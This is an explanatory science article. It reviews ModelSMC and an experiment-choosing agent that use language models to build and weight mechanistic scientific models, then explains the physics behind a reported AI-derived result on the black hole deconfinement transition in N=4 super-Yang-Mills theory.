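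ModelSMC weights each new program using a surrogate likelihood, because the exact likelihood is impractical to compute. To build the surrogate, ModelSMC draws parameter values from the prior, runs the program with each of them (5,000 times in the neuroscience task), and uses the results to estimate how probable any output is for any parameters. The surrogate does the reverse of DINGO's network, which estimates parameters from data.

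Training a new network for each of 150 candidates would be slow, so for the two tasks with real data the group used TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained to fill in tables. Each row of the table holds one simulation's parameters and outputs. TabPFN takes these rows as examples and gives a probability density for the next row, one column at a time, without further training.

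The program then averages the surrogate likelihood over parameter values. In the epidemic task it simply draws 5,000 values from the prior. In the tasks with real data it draws 500 from an estimated posterior, where the likelihood is high, and corrects for having favoured those values. (The correction factor in the paper's appendix is upside down. If the code has the same slip, the scores for those two tasks are off, but it is more likely a mistake in the write-up.)

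The program multiplies the likelihoods of independent observations, which makes the weights very uneven. If one candidate makes each of ten recordings twice as probable as another does, its weight ends up $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as large.

At the end of the round, the language model gets the code and scores of each new candidate and writes a short diagnosis of up to two problems, including how severe each one is, where it is in the code and how to fix it. If a program crashed or ran too long, the feedback also includes the error, so a later rewrite can fix the bug and keep a good idea.

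The paper reproduces one such exchange from the neuroscience task. The starting program had two empty slots for extra ion channels, and the feedback correctly stated that their parameters had no effect. It also recommended a specific channel, the M-type potassium current, and gave equations for it. The prompt for the next rewrite included this advice.

### The consistency theorem

ModelSMC differs from most earlier systems of this kind in having an explicit target. Other groups have had language models write and revise scientific models, but they usually defined their systems by prompts, agent roles and rules of thumb for selection. With a target, one can ask whether the algorithm would reach it. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version does. If $\pi$ is the posterior over programs and $\varphi$ any bounded function of a program, then

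$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\varphi(m_i) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi(m)] \quad \text{as } N \to \infty,$$

where the convergence is in probability and the variance shrinks like $1/N$. For instance, let $\varphi$ be 1 for programs with an M-type current and 0 for all others. The total weight of the candidates with that current then approaches the posterior probability that the current belongs in the model. Four times as many candidates halve the typical error.

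The theorem has four assumptions, and the working algorithm doesn't fully meet them:

- The language model must have some chance of writing every program that has a nonzero posterior probability. Nobody can check this. If it never writes some good model, the weights converge to the posterior over the programs it can write, and nothing in the output gives a warning.
- The importance weights must have an upper limit. This is also hard to verify, though it helps that the surrogate gives finite values.
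- After resampling, the new candidates must be independent of each other given their parents. The feedback and family history in the prompts mean that this holds only approximately.
- The likelihoods must be exact. ModelSMC uses surrogates, which can be wrong, especially if the simulations look unlike the real data.

The proof also needs to account for how the language model came to propose each program. Without feedback, its proposals would follow the prior, and the likelihood alone would be the right weight. But the feedback depends on the data, so the language model writes programs that are already likely to fit them. The correct weight is

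$$\tilde w = p(x \mid m)\,\frac{p(m \mid \text{earlier programs})}{q(m \mid \text{earlier programs, feedback})},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the proposal as the language model actually made it. If the feedback makes some mechanism ten times as likely to appear, the fraction should divide its weight by ten. Wahl and colleagues leave the fraction out because they have no way to calculate it, so popular advice gets extra credit.

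Cloning probably causes another bias. According to the paper, clones do no harm because they keep their old weights. But resampling has already given the good candidates more copies, and if each copy also keeps its full likelihood as a weight, the same data count twice. In the example with four candidates, resampling usually produces three copies of the leader and one rival. If the program clones all of them and weights them as the printed algorithm specifies, the leader's share is $2.1/2.2$, or about 95%, when it should be about 70%. Standard methods avoid this by making the weights equal after resampling. The error hardly matters when one model is far better than the rest, but when the candidates are close, it makes the leader look like a clear winner.

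Wahl and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept, which seems fair. It shows what a sampler of this type could do with exact calculations and unlimited candidates, but does not guarantee the same for 50 programs with approximate weights.

### A test without a language model

The first experiment did not use the language model. The group made 20 artificial models, each a mixture of bell curves in ten dimensions, and drew 1,000 data points from one of them, the true model. ModelSMC picked one of the 20 at random instead of rewriting a model. Over ten runs for each of five true models, the true model came to make up about 80% of the population.

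The true model's share can't get much higher, because the program keeps replacing candidates. Even if every copy holds the true model, only 80% are kept at the next step, and the random replacements are right one time in twenty, so the share becomes $0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81$. It then drifts down until the effective sample size falls below the threshold and resampling raises the share again.

So the selection works when the right answer is available. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model would come up with that answer, because the initial population already contained five copies of every model, including the right one.

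### A missing hormone

The other experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older and less capable than Fable 5.2, the model Anthropic credits with the black hole results.

One of these tasks concerned aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. Researchers at Boehringer Ingelheim work on problems of this sort. The group took a simulator of potassium in the blood, published in 2022, and replaced the part that controls aldosterone with a constant, so the hormone no longer responded to anything. ModelSMC then had to supply the missing part.

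The data came from a 1972 study. Healthy volunteers spent six to ten days on diets with high or low potassium and high or low sodium, then received potassium chloride through a drip for two hours. The researchers measured potassium and aldosterone at five times, from the start of the drip to three hours after it ended. Four diets, five times and two substances give 40 numbers.

In every run, nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the one the group had removed. Simulations with these models followed the measurements well, which is a good result for so little data. Wahl and colleagues conclude that the 40 numbers are enough to rule out broad classes of alternatives. That goes further than the experiment allows, because the numbers can only be evidence against alternatives that Claude wrote. Claude had probably also read about aldosterone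 during training, perhaps including the 2022 model, so part of the agreement may come from memory.

### An extra current in a nerve cell

The neuroscience task started from the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for how a nerve cell fires. The cell's membrane contains channels that open and close depending on the voltage, letting charged atoms through. Sodium rushing in produces a voltage spike, and potassium flowing out ends it. The group gave ModelSMC a version with sodium, potassium and leak currents and asked it to find what was missing, using ten recordings from the public Allen Cell Types Database.

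The models that got the highest weights had an M-type current, a slow flow of potassium out of the cell. In the form that Claude's feedback suggested, it is

$$I_M = g\,p\,(V - E_K), \qquad p_\infty(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V - V_{1/2})/10}}.$$

Here $V$ is the voltage in millivolts, $g$ the maximum conductance and $E_K$ the voltage towards which potassium pulls the cell. The fraction of open channels, $p$, moves slowly towards $p_\infty$. With a typical $V_{1/2}$ of −35 millivolts, $p_\infty$ is about 3% at −70 millivolts, near the resting voltage of many cells, and 50% at −35 millivolts. A single spike ends before many channels open. After several spikes more channels are open, and they close slowly, so the cell takes longer to reach the next spike. Neuroscientists call this gradual slowing spike-frequency adaptation.

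The best models reproduced the slowing better than the original did. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because ModelSMC had not selected for the slowing. To calculate the likelihoods, the group reduced each recording to seven numbers: the count of spikes, the mean and spread of the resting voltage, and four numbers for the overall distribution of voltages. None of them directly measures the gaps between spikes.

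It was not a new discovery, though, because the M-type current has been in textbooks for decades and the group's own 2020 version of this neuron model already included one. Claude also got a good deal of help from the prompt, which stated that ion channels were missing, provided slots for two, described the firing as regular, and warned against channels that cause bursts. Wahl and colleagues ask whether such systems find new mechanisms or only rediscover known ones. They answer that their contribution is the method, and that novelty will depend on the application. That is reasonable, but the paper has no example of a mechanism that scientists didn't already know.

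### How the scores compare

The group compared ModelSMC with two alternatives. The first, FunSearch+, is the group's extension of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs in several separate populations and shows the language model the better ones. FunSearch+ works only with Python, so it couldn't run the kidney task, which is in R. The second was ModelSMC with a single candidate, which Claude rewrites 150 times in a row. This removes the population and the resampling but keeps everything else.

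A third task was an artificial epidemic in which people move at random from susceptible to infected to recovered. Each score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood $p(x \mid m)$ for the best program in a run. Lower is better, and a score one point lower means the data are about 2.7 times as probable. The table gives medians over ten runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | Single candidate |
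|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −48,794 (−51,910 to −48,294) | −45,835 (−50,185 to −38,023) | −57,028 (−59,614 to −47,127) |
| Nerve cell | 254.58 (250.46 to 259.52) | 256.00 (255.05 to 260.50) | 243.27 (232.39 to 258.08) |
| Kidney | not available | 42.85 (41.54 to 45.62) | 36.54 (34.95 to 38.31) |

The single candidate has the best median on all three tasks, though Wahl and colleagues describe the performance as comparable. The intervals overlap on the nerve cell and the epidemic, so the lead there could be luck, but they don't overlap on the kidney. The 6.3-point difference on the kidney means the data are about 550 times as probable under the typical best program from the single chain as under the one from the full algorithm, which is a large difference by the standard ModelSMC itself uses for weighting.

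The epidemic scores are harder to interpret. The group divided the three counts by the total population, so they always add up to one and any two determine the third. A surrogate can raise its density almost without limit by fitting that constraint more tightly, and gaps of thousands of points may partly reflect how tightly each surrogate fits it.

The group then varied the design on the nerve cell task, running each variant five times. The default scored 256.00, where lower is better. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 254.49, about as well as Claude, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. A much shorter prompt gave 262.18, only slightly worse than the default, so the hints mattered less for the score than one might expect. Weighting by squared error instead of likelihood gave 264.65, with a very wide interval.

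The total number of new programs was the same for every population size. The median was 267.01 with 150 candidates and 5 rounds, and 248.02 with 5 candidates and 150 rounds. Together with the single-candidate results, this suggests that many successive revisions improve the best program more than a broad population does. Cutting the simulations per candidate from 5,000 to 200 gave 266.91, with an interval (264.11 to 292.58) entirely above the default's (255.05 to 262.03). This cut probably made the results significantly worse, as far as five runs can show, although Wahl and colleagues write that no single change did.

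A user who wants only one good simulator could repeatedly rewrite a single candidate. The case for ModelSMC therefore depends on how well its weighted population helps users compare competing explanations. Even this advantage is limited, because the single chain of rewrites also produces 150 programs with likelihoods that a user could compare.

### Interpreting the candidates

A run gives the scientist many programs, some hundreds of lines long, each with a weight. The third step in the Tübingen post is making sense of such models. The closest equivalent in the ModelSMC paper is an analysis of all 1,445 usable candidates from the ten nerve cell runs.

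The group used a language model for the reading. It first described, in its own words, which channels the programs in a sample of about 15% had added to the original. The sample included good and bad programs alike. In a second call, the language model sorted these descriptions into families and 11 subtypes, according to details such as how a channel opens and whether it also shuts down by itself. It then assigned every program to one of them, and the group compared the weights. (Claude also writes a summary of at most five lines with each new simulator, listing the main variables and what depends on what.)

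| Channels added | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| M-type only | 1,084 | 75.0% |
| M-type and persistent sodium | 216 | 14.9% |
| M-type and h-type | 80 | 5.5% |
| M-type and A-type | 35 | 2.4% |
| None | 10 | 0.7% |
| Unclear | 11 | 0.8% |

Programs with only the M-type current ranked first in nine of the ten runs. The paper describes them as having the "lowest weights", but this evidently refers to the negative logarithm of the weights, where lower is better, because the same passage says they outperformed the original model. Programs with a second extra channel did worse overall, though some also got high weights.

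The runs did agree, but they tested few alternatives to the M-type current. About 98% of the programs contained it, ten had no extra channel, and no family in the list had a different channel without it. The analysis is good evidence that the M-type current improves on the original model and that a second channel usually adds little. It can't show that the M-type current beats, for example, an A-type current alone, because Claude hardly ever tried that. At least in the run the paper reproduces, the feedback after the first round recommended the M-type current, and that advice carried over to later programs. The ten runs also started from the same program and used the same language model, so they were likely to make similar choices, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent research groups.

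Sorting programs with a language model adds some risk, because two programs may have similar descriptions but behave differently when they run. Wahl and colleagues would like a measure of similarity between programs so they could group candidates without relying on labels, but they don't have one yet.

### An agent that also chooses experiments

ModelSMC works from a fixed dataset. If two mechanisms fit the same recordings equally well, more rounds won't distinguish them, and the scientist needs a new experiment. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system that also chooses the experiment. Like ModelSMC, the system scores a population of mechanistic models, but its language model only proposes models. Ordinary numerical methods fit and weight them and choose the experiments.

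The agent looks for the experiment with the highest expected information gain,

$$\chi^* = \arg\max_{\chi}\, I(M; Y_\chi \mid D),$$

which is how much the outcome $Y_\chi$ of experiment $\chi$ should reduce the uncertainty about the model $M$, given the data $D$ so far. Suppose two models of the tea are equally probable, and only one of them includes evaporation. Measuring the same cup again may be of little use, because both models can fit ordinary cooling. Moving the tea to a very humid room at the same temperature is better. Without evaporation in the model nothing should change, while the other model predicts slower cooling. If the outcome would settle the matter, the gain is one bit, and if both models predict the same outcome, it is zero. In practice Murphy uses an approximation that favours experiments on which the weighted models disagree most.

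After each experiment, the agent checks whether its best model still predicts well. If it doesn't, the language model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests) suggests new models, and the agent calculates their weights from all the data. By default, every model in the pool has the same prior, so the language model's habits affect which models are in the pool but not their starting weights. This also avoids double-counting clones.

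Murphy tested the agent on simulated chemical reactions, blood sugar and nerve cells. In the chemistry tests, it had to find the formula for a reaction's speed from seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity, starting with three measurements and choosing 22 more. On average it needed far fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system, to reach the same accuracy. The average covers 115 of 171 attempted runs, since the comparison was possible only where the earlier system gave a usable formula at every stage.

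The results are more mixed for the three formulas that Murphy prints, each after 15 experiments. The threshold for success was an error of 0.05. On a simple reaction, the agent had an error of 0.002 and LLM-AutoSciLab had 0.011. On a complicated one, the agent had 0.033 and LLM-AutoSciLab had 0.750. On a third reaction, whose speed follows a power law, the agent settled on a curve that levels off and had an error of 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab found nearly the right power and had an error of 0.018.

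In the blood sugar test, the agent chose four meals and insulin doses for each of 30 virtual patients, after two initial trials, and predicted the effect of new meals and doses better than the other methods did. For the nerve cells, it chose eight patterns of electrical stimulation. The most important factor there was whether the models included the random opening and closing of channels. In one example, the error was 0.38 with this randomness and 7.41 without it.

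Murphy judged the models by how well they predicted new experiments, not by whether they had the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same outcomes. This goal is more modest than Wahl and colleagues' and easier to check. Neither system has been shown to find an unknown mechanism in real data. Choosing experiments would not help with black hole mergers, since astronomers can only observe the mergers that happen.

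## Does the black hole transition survive where spacetime loses its shape?

Claude had no data to fit in its black hole work. The first of the two problems that Anthropic reported depends on the sign of one number, $b$, in a theory without gravity. Claude found that $b$ is negative, which means the switch from hot gas to black hole stays abrupt even where spacetime has no definite shape. If $b$ were positive, two gradual changes would replace it.

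According to *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026), physicists found in 1999 that a transition also exists where the ordinary gravity of Hawking and Page's calculation no longer applies. Reed adds that a group set out the calculation that would show whether it is abrupt there too in 2003, but nobody finished it. The group was almost certainly Ofer Aharony, Joseph Marsano, Shiraz Minwalla, Kyriakos Papadodimas and Mark Van Raamsdonk. Their paper, *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition* (2003), describes the same two possible outcomes that EconoTimes attributes to the 2003 study.

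### Hot gas or a black hole

A system in contact with a heat bath settles into the state with the lowest free energy,

$$F = E - TS,$$

where $E$ is the energy, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy. Low energy and high entropy both help a state win, and entropy counts for more as the temperature rises. (In terms of the partition function, $F = -k_B T \ln Z$.) Ice has less energy than water and water has more entropy, so ice wins in the cold and water wins in the warm.

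The same competition takes place in anti-de Sitter space, the spacetime that traps heat like a box. Hawking and Page worked with four dimensions, but the case that matters here has five. Let $L$ be the radius of curvature of the space and $r$ the horizon radius of a black hole without spin or charge. In units where $\hbar$, $c$ and $k_B$ are all 1, so that temperatures come out as one over a length, general relativity gives

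$$T = \frac{2r^2 + L^2}{2\pi r L^2}, \qquad F = \frac{\pi r^2 (L^2 - r^2)}{8 G L^2}.$$

The hot gas's free energy lacks the enormous factor $1/G$, so it is practically zero on this scale. The black hole is therefore favored when its own $F$ is negative.

| Horizon radius (in units of $L$) | Temperature (in units of $1/L$) | Free energy (in units of $\pi L^2/8G$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.626 | 0.08 |
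| 0.50 | 0.477 | 0.19 |
| 0.71 | 0.450 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.477 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.584 | −2.81 |

Below a temperature of $0.450/L$ no black hole can be in balance with the heat around it. Above that there are always two, a small one and a large one. The small one gets hotter as it shrinks, as black holes do in ordinary space, and always loses to the gas. The large one draws level with the gas when $F = 0$, which means $r = L$ and

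$$T = \frac{3}{2\pi L} \approx \frac{0.477}{L}.$$

This is the Hawking-Page temperature. For a space with a curvature radius of one metre, it is about a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero.

At that temperature the energy jumps from almost nothing to $3\pi L^2/4G$. Physicists call a transition with such a jump first-order, and the energy it absorbs is the latent heat, as when water boils. In a continuous transition the energy doesn't jump. For example, when a magnet loses its magnetism on heating, its magnetisation shrinks gradually to zero.

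A finite $F$ requires a finite action, but Hong and Roychowdhury (2026) explain in *Anatomy of AdS black hole on-shell actions* that the action of a black hole in AdS is infinite because the space has infinite volume. One remedy is to cut the space off at a large distance, add terms on the cutoff surface that cancel the infinity, and then move the surface outwards. Another is to subtract the action of AdS with only heat in it. For spinning, charged black holes in five dimensions, Hong and Roychowdhury found that the first method works in a natural set of coordinates, apart from a constant, and that subtraction at a fixed radius in those coordinates gives the wrong answer. For the plain black hole in the table, both methods give the same transition temperature.

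### The same transition without gravity

The theory on the boundary of this five-dimensional space is $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills, a relative of the theory of quarks and gluons. (The 4 is the number of supersymmetries, which are symmetries between two classes of particle.) It has gluons, four types of fermion and six types of scalar, which are particles without spin. Each of these particles carries one colour and one anticolour. Gluons in nature come in three colours, but theorists let the number of colours, $N$, be very large, which gives about $N^2$ varieties of each type of particle.

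EconoTimes does not name the theory in which Claude worked, but it is very likely $\mathcal{N}=4$. The 2003 paper singles out that theory as the case whose transition may be connected to black hole formation in five-dimensional AdS.

In this theory space is a sphere with three dimensions instead of two, and its radius $R$ can be set equal to $L$. Field lines that leave a colour charge can't run off to infinity on a sphere, so they have to end on another charge, and the total colour must always cancel. At low temperature the few particles present can only form neutral combinations, and the number of different combinations does not grow with $N$. At high temperature there are so many particles that overall neutrality hardly restricts any one of them, and all $N^2$ varieties contribute. The free energy therefore goes from order 1 to order $N^2$ as the temperature rises, which is deconfinement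 on a sphere.

The duality connects the two descriptions through

$$\frac{L^3}{G} = \frac{2N^2}{\pi},$$

so a free energy proportional to $N^2$ on the boundary is one proportional to $1/G$ in the bulk, which is just what distinguishes the black hole from the gas. The latent heat of the Hawking-Page transition becomes $\tfrac{3}{2}N^2/R$. The formula also shows why $N$ must go to infinity. A quantum system with finitely many kinds of particle on a finite sphere has a perfectly smooth partition function, and a true jump appears only in the limit where $G$ goes to zero.

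How strongly the particles interact depends on another number, the 't Hooft coupling $\lambda$. The gravity side is really a string theory, in which every particle is a vibrating string with a typical length $\ell_s$, and

$$\left(\frac{L}{\ell_s}\right)^4 = \lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the radius of curvature of the space is ten string lengths. A string then looks almost like a point, and general relativity is a decent approximation that improves as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 1/10{,}000$, the radius is a tenth of a string length. A string is now larger than the distance over which the space bends, so nothing in the theory can probe a smooth shape, and the formulas for $T$ and $F$ above are meaningless. Reed describes this as the universe shrinking towards a scale at which spacetime has no definite shape. That is fair if size is measured in string lengths, but in units set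 by $G$ the space stays huge as long as $N$ does.

On the boundary, physicists can treat the interactions at small $\lambda$ as small corrections. The sphere helps because every particle on it has a minimum energy. In infinite flat space, hot gluons with very long wavelengths spoil this kind of expansion.

### The Hagedorn temperature

The starting point is $\lambda = 0$, where the particles don't interact and only the neutrality rule links them. A neutral combination is like a closed necklace. Each bead is a particle in one of its possible motions on the sphere, and its anticolour matches the colour of the next bead. The transition temperature follows from counting the possible necklaces.

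The weight of a bead with energy $E$ is $e^{-E/T}$. With $x = e^{-1/RT}$, a bead of energy $1/R$ has weight $x$, one of energy $2/R$ has weight $x^2$, and so on. The cheapest beads are the six scalars at energy $1/R$. Sixteen fermion states follow at $1.5/R$, and 30 states at $2/R$ (24 scalar and 6 gluon). The sum over all beads is

$$z(x) = 6x + 16x^{3/2} + 30x^2 + \dots = \frac{2x\,(3-\sqrt{x})}{(1-\sqrt{x})^3}.$$

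A necklace of $k$ beads contributes roughly $z^k/k$, where dividing by $k$ avoids counting rotations of the same necklace separately. The sum of $z^k/k$ over all lengths is finite when $z$ is below 1 and infinite when $z$ reaches 1. At $z = 1$, the number of necklaces grows with energy as fast as the weight of each one falls. Rolf Hagedorn found such a limit in the 1960s while studying the particles produced in nuclear collisions, and theorists call the temperature at which it occurs the Hagedorn temperature.

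To find it, set $z = 1$ and write $y$ for $\sqrt{x}$. Then $2y^2(3-y) = (1-y)^3$, or

$$y^3 - 3y^2 - 3y + 1 = (y+1)(y^2 - 4y + 1) = 0.$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $y = 2 - \sqrt{3}$, so

$$x = 7 - 4\sqrt{3} \approx 0.072, \qquad T_H = \frac{1}{R\,\ln(1/x)} \approx \frac{0.380}{R}.$$

At this temperature, scalars account for 58% of $z$, fermions for 38% and gluons for 4%. Pure Yang-Mills theory, which has only gluons, gives the same equation with $x$ in place of $\sqrt{x}$, so its Hagedorn temperature is exactly twice as high, about $0.759/R$.

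Ekhammar, Minahan and Thull count states in this way for a more general $\mathcal{N}=4$ gas, in which the particles' charges or spins also affect their weight, and use string theory for the other end, where $\lambda$ is large. There the Hagedorn temperature grows like $\lambda^{1/4}$. For $\lambda = 10{,}000$ it is above $1/R$, more than twice the Hawking-Page temperature. A strongly interacting theory that heats up slowly therefore turns into a black hole at a temperature well below its Hagedorn temperature.

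With no interactions, the transition occurs exactly at the Hagedorn temperature. Weak interactions might leave it there or move it slightly below, and at strong coupling it is also below. According to the 2003 paper, the answer depends on the type of transition. A single abrupt transition generically occurs below the Hagedorn temperature, while the first of two continuous transitions occurs right at it.

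### How the sign of $b$ decides

Near the transition, one variable is enough to tell the phases apart. Time is again a circle, and following the gluon field once around it gives $N$ angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. Their average,

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j},$$

is the Polyakov loop. One can imagine the angles as $N$ people standing around the edge of a round table. If they are evenly spread, their centre of mass is in the middle of the table and $u = 0$. If they crowd to one side, $|u|$ lies between 0 and 1. The size of $u$ also measures what it would cost to add a lone colour charge, and $u = 0$ means that the cost is infinite. Yamada and Yaffe, in *Phase Diagram of N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory with R-Symmetry Chemical Potentials*, use it in this theory to define the confined phase, with $u = 0$, and the deconfined one, with $u$ different from zero.

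For small $|u|$, the free energy has the form

$$\frac{F(u)}{N^2 T} = a\,|u|^2 + b\,|u|^4.$$

Without interactions, $a = 1 - z$ and $b = 0$. The 1 comes from a repulsion that spreads the angles out, and the $-z$ comes from an attraction due to all the particles that become available when the angles bunch. So $a$ is positive below the Hagedorn temperature, zero at it and negative above it. The formula holds up to $|u| = \tfrac12$, where the density of angles, $(1 + 2|u|\cos\theta)/2\pi$, drops to zero at $\theta = \pi$. If $|u|$ rises further, a gap opens there and the free energy rises more steeply.

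At $T_H$ the free theory has $a = b = 0$, so the free energy is the same for every $|u|$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$. The free transition is technically first-order, since $|u|$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$ at a single temperature, but no barrier separates the phases. The sign of even a tiny $b$ will therefore determine what kind of transition occurs.

Suppose $b$ is negative. The free energy at $|u| = \tfrac12$ is $a/4 - |b|/16$, which is negative when $a < |b|/4$. When $a$ first drops below this threshold, it is still positive, so the temperature is still below $T_H$ and $u = 0$ is still a local minimum. A hump at $|u|^2 = a/(2|b|)$ separates the two minima, so $|u|$ jumps from 0 to a little over $\tfrac12$ instead of changing continuously.

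If $b$ is positive, $u = 0$ stays best until $a$ reaches zero. After that the minimum is at

$$|u|^2 = \frac{-a}{2b},$$

which grows from zero without a jump. When $a$ has fallen to $-b/2$, $|u|$ arrives at $\tfrac12$ and the gap opens. This is another continuous transition, and a very gentle one. Energy and heat capacity both stay continuous, and only the next derivative jumps, which makes it third-order.

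This table gives the value of $|u|$ with the lowest free energy, using the standard formula for the free energy that a gap adds. The values of $b$ are only for illustration and are much larger than weak interactions would produce.

| Temperature | $b = -0.1$ | $b = 0$ | $b = +0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% below $T_H$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% below $T_H$ | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% above $T_H$ | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
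| 1.3% above $T_H$ | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2.5% above $T_H$ | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

All three columns are similar a few per cent above $T_H$. The open question was whether, over a very narrow range of temperatures, the energy rises in one step or along a steep slope.

The step itself is not small. Near the transition the energy is $N^2|u|^2$ times $x\,dz/dx$, divided by $R$, and at the Hagedorn temperature $x\,dz/dx$ is exactly $\tfrac32$. With $|u| = \tfrac12$ this gives

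$$\Delta E = \frac{3}{8}\,\frac{N^2}{R}.$$

If $b$ is negative, the latent heat therefore approaches a quarter of the Hawking-Page value of $\tfrac32 N^2/R$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. There would be no latent heat with a positive $b$, however small.

### Why it took three loops

Physicists use Feynman diagrams to calculate the effect of interactions. Lines in a diagram stand for particles, and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. Each additional closed loop adds a factor of $\lambda$. One-loop diagrams give the free theory, two-loop diagrams give the first correction, proportional to $\lambda$, and three-loop diagrams give the next, proportional to $\lambda^2$.

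When $N$ is large, only diagrams that can be drawn on a sphere without crossing lines matter. Each diagram divides the sphere into one more region than it has loops, and each region contributes a factor that depends on the angles, such as $u$ or its complex conjugate. The term $|u|^4$ needs four such factors, and therefore four regions, so it first appears with three loops. *Phase transitions in higher derivative gravity and gauge theory* (2007) also attributes $|u|^4$ terms to three-loop calculations.

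The two-loop diagrams also affect $b$ by a detour. With three regions they can link two factors of $u$ to one factor of $u_2$, the average of $e^{2i\theta_j}$. When $u$ moves away from zero it then drags $u_2$ along, and this lowers the free energy. Write $A\lambda$ for the strength of the link, $B\lambda^2$ for the direct three-loop contribution and $c$ for the stiffness of $u_2$, meaning how fast the free energy rises with $|u_2|^2$. Minimising over $u_2$ gives

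$$b = \lambda^2\left(B - \frac{A^2}{c}\right).$$

The detour always lowers $b$, which favours an abrupt transition. But $B$ can have either sign, and a large enough positive $B$ would outweigh the detour. Finding out whether it does requires evaluating both, which means calculating the three-loop diagrams.

Reed leaves open why the 2003 calculation was so hard. Much of the difficulty comes from working on a sphere. In flat space, particles travel as plane waves, and momentum conservation removes most of the sums. On a sphere, they vibrate in patterns called spherical harmonics. Every point where lines meet in a diagram requires an integral over a product of these patterns, and each diagram is a sum over several infinite sets of them. Some of the sums diverge separately and give a finite result only when combined correctly. $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills also has fermions and scalars in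 addition to gluons, which means many more diagrams.

Aharony and the same four colleagues did complete the calculation for pure Yang-Mills theory, which has only gluons. In *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* (2005), they calculated the partition function up to three loops and found a negative $b$, so deconfinement is abrupt. They had to assume a small sphere because the theory's coupling depends on distance and is weak only at short distances. In $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills the coupling is the same at all distances, so $\lambda$ can be chosen freely and the sphere's radius only sets the unit of temperature. In a separate test, the methods behind the 2005 result later reproduced the first correction to the Hagedorn temperature of pure Yang-Mills theory that other methods had given.

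*A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory* reports a positive coefficient, $b = 0.00503$ (in units set by the coupling), for gluons on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere. This theory therefore deconfines continuously, and the gap opens at a slightly higher temperature. Since $b$ has opposite signs in two closely related theories, it could have had either sign in $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills.

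The sign convention for $b$ varies in this literature. Some papers put a minus sign before the quartic term, so their positive $b$ is the abrupt case. *Phase transitions in higher derivative gravity and gauge theory* does this, so it calls the $b$ of pure Yang-Mills theory positive, although it refers to the same 2005 result.

### What the negative sign settles

According to EconoTimes, the preprint of 7 November gives $b$ as a negative number times $\lambda^2$, the form the three-loop argument predicts. If the result is an abrupt switch, as Reed reports, the preprint uses the convention of the 2003 paper. Claude did nearly every part of the calculation itself, and a second calculation using a different method agreed.

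If the calculation is correct, the conclusion holds for weak enough interactions. The corrections Claude left out are proportional to higher powers of $\lambda$, so they shrink faster than $\lambda^2$ and can't change the sign of $b$ once $\lambda$ is small enough. The leading term alone doesn't show how small $\lambda$ must be.

A negative $b$ also makes the weakly interacting theory resemble gravity in more than the abruptness of the transition. In AdS just above the Hawking-Page temperature, the candidate states are the gas, the large black hole and the small, unstable black hole between them. Their counterparts on the boundary are, respectively, the minimum at $u = 0$, the minimum just above $|u| = \tfrac12$ and the hump between the two minima. As the temperature rises, the hump moves towards $u = 0$ and disappears at the Hagedorn temperature. The small black hole likewise shrinks as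 it gets hotter. With a positive $b$ there would have been no hump, so the small black hole would have had no counterpart at weak coupling.

The two ends also fit together more simply than they would have if $b$ were positive. The transition would then have been continuous for small $\lambda$ and abrupt for large $\lambda$, so its character would have had to change somewhere in between. Instead, a single line of abrupt transitions could run from small to large $\lambda$, with the temperature rising from $0.380/R$ to $0.477/R$. *Dissolved deconfinement* (2008), which uses the reversed sign convention, had already pointed out that in the abrupt case the phases at weak coupling look like those of strongly coupled $\mathcal{N}=4$ super-Yang-Mills, and that it might be possible to extrapolate between them.

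This is still a conjecture, since the transition could in principle become continuous at some intermediate coupling and then abrupt again. Neither method covers that range, because general relativity requires a large $\lambda$ and the diagrams require a small one.

Whether the hot phase at small $\lambda$ counts as a black hole is partly a matter of definition. Like the black hole at large $\lambda$, it has an entropy proportional to $N^2$ and appears abruptly. But a horizon is a surface in spacetime, and at small $\lambda$ there is no smooth spacetime to contain one. The 2003 paper suggested that deconfinement may in general be the formation of a black hole in a dual string theory. On that reading, Claude's result is about black holes that are too strongly curved for Einstein's equations to describe. A more cautious physicist could call it a result about hot gluons and their partners, which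 turn into a black hole as the coupling grows. The calculation and the sign of $b$ are the same on either reading.

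## What limit did Claude find for the modular bootstrap?

The second result in the black hole post is a limit on what the modular bootstrap can prove. According to Anthropic, Claude found "the exact limit of the simplest version" of the technique. The simplest version is most likely the one that ignores spin. It puts a ceiling on the energy of the lightest object, particle or black hole, that a theory of gravity in three-dimensional anti-de Sitter space must contain. Anthropic's summary doesn't give a number for the result. If Anthropic means the spinless version, earlier proofs place the ceiling between $c/12$ and about $c/8.5$ for large $c$, where $c$ is the theory's central charge, and numerical work suggests about $c/9.1$.

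### The central charge and the spectrum

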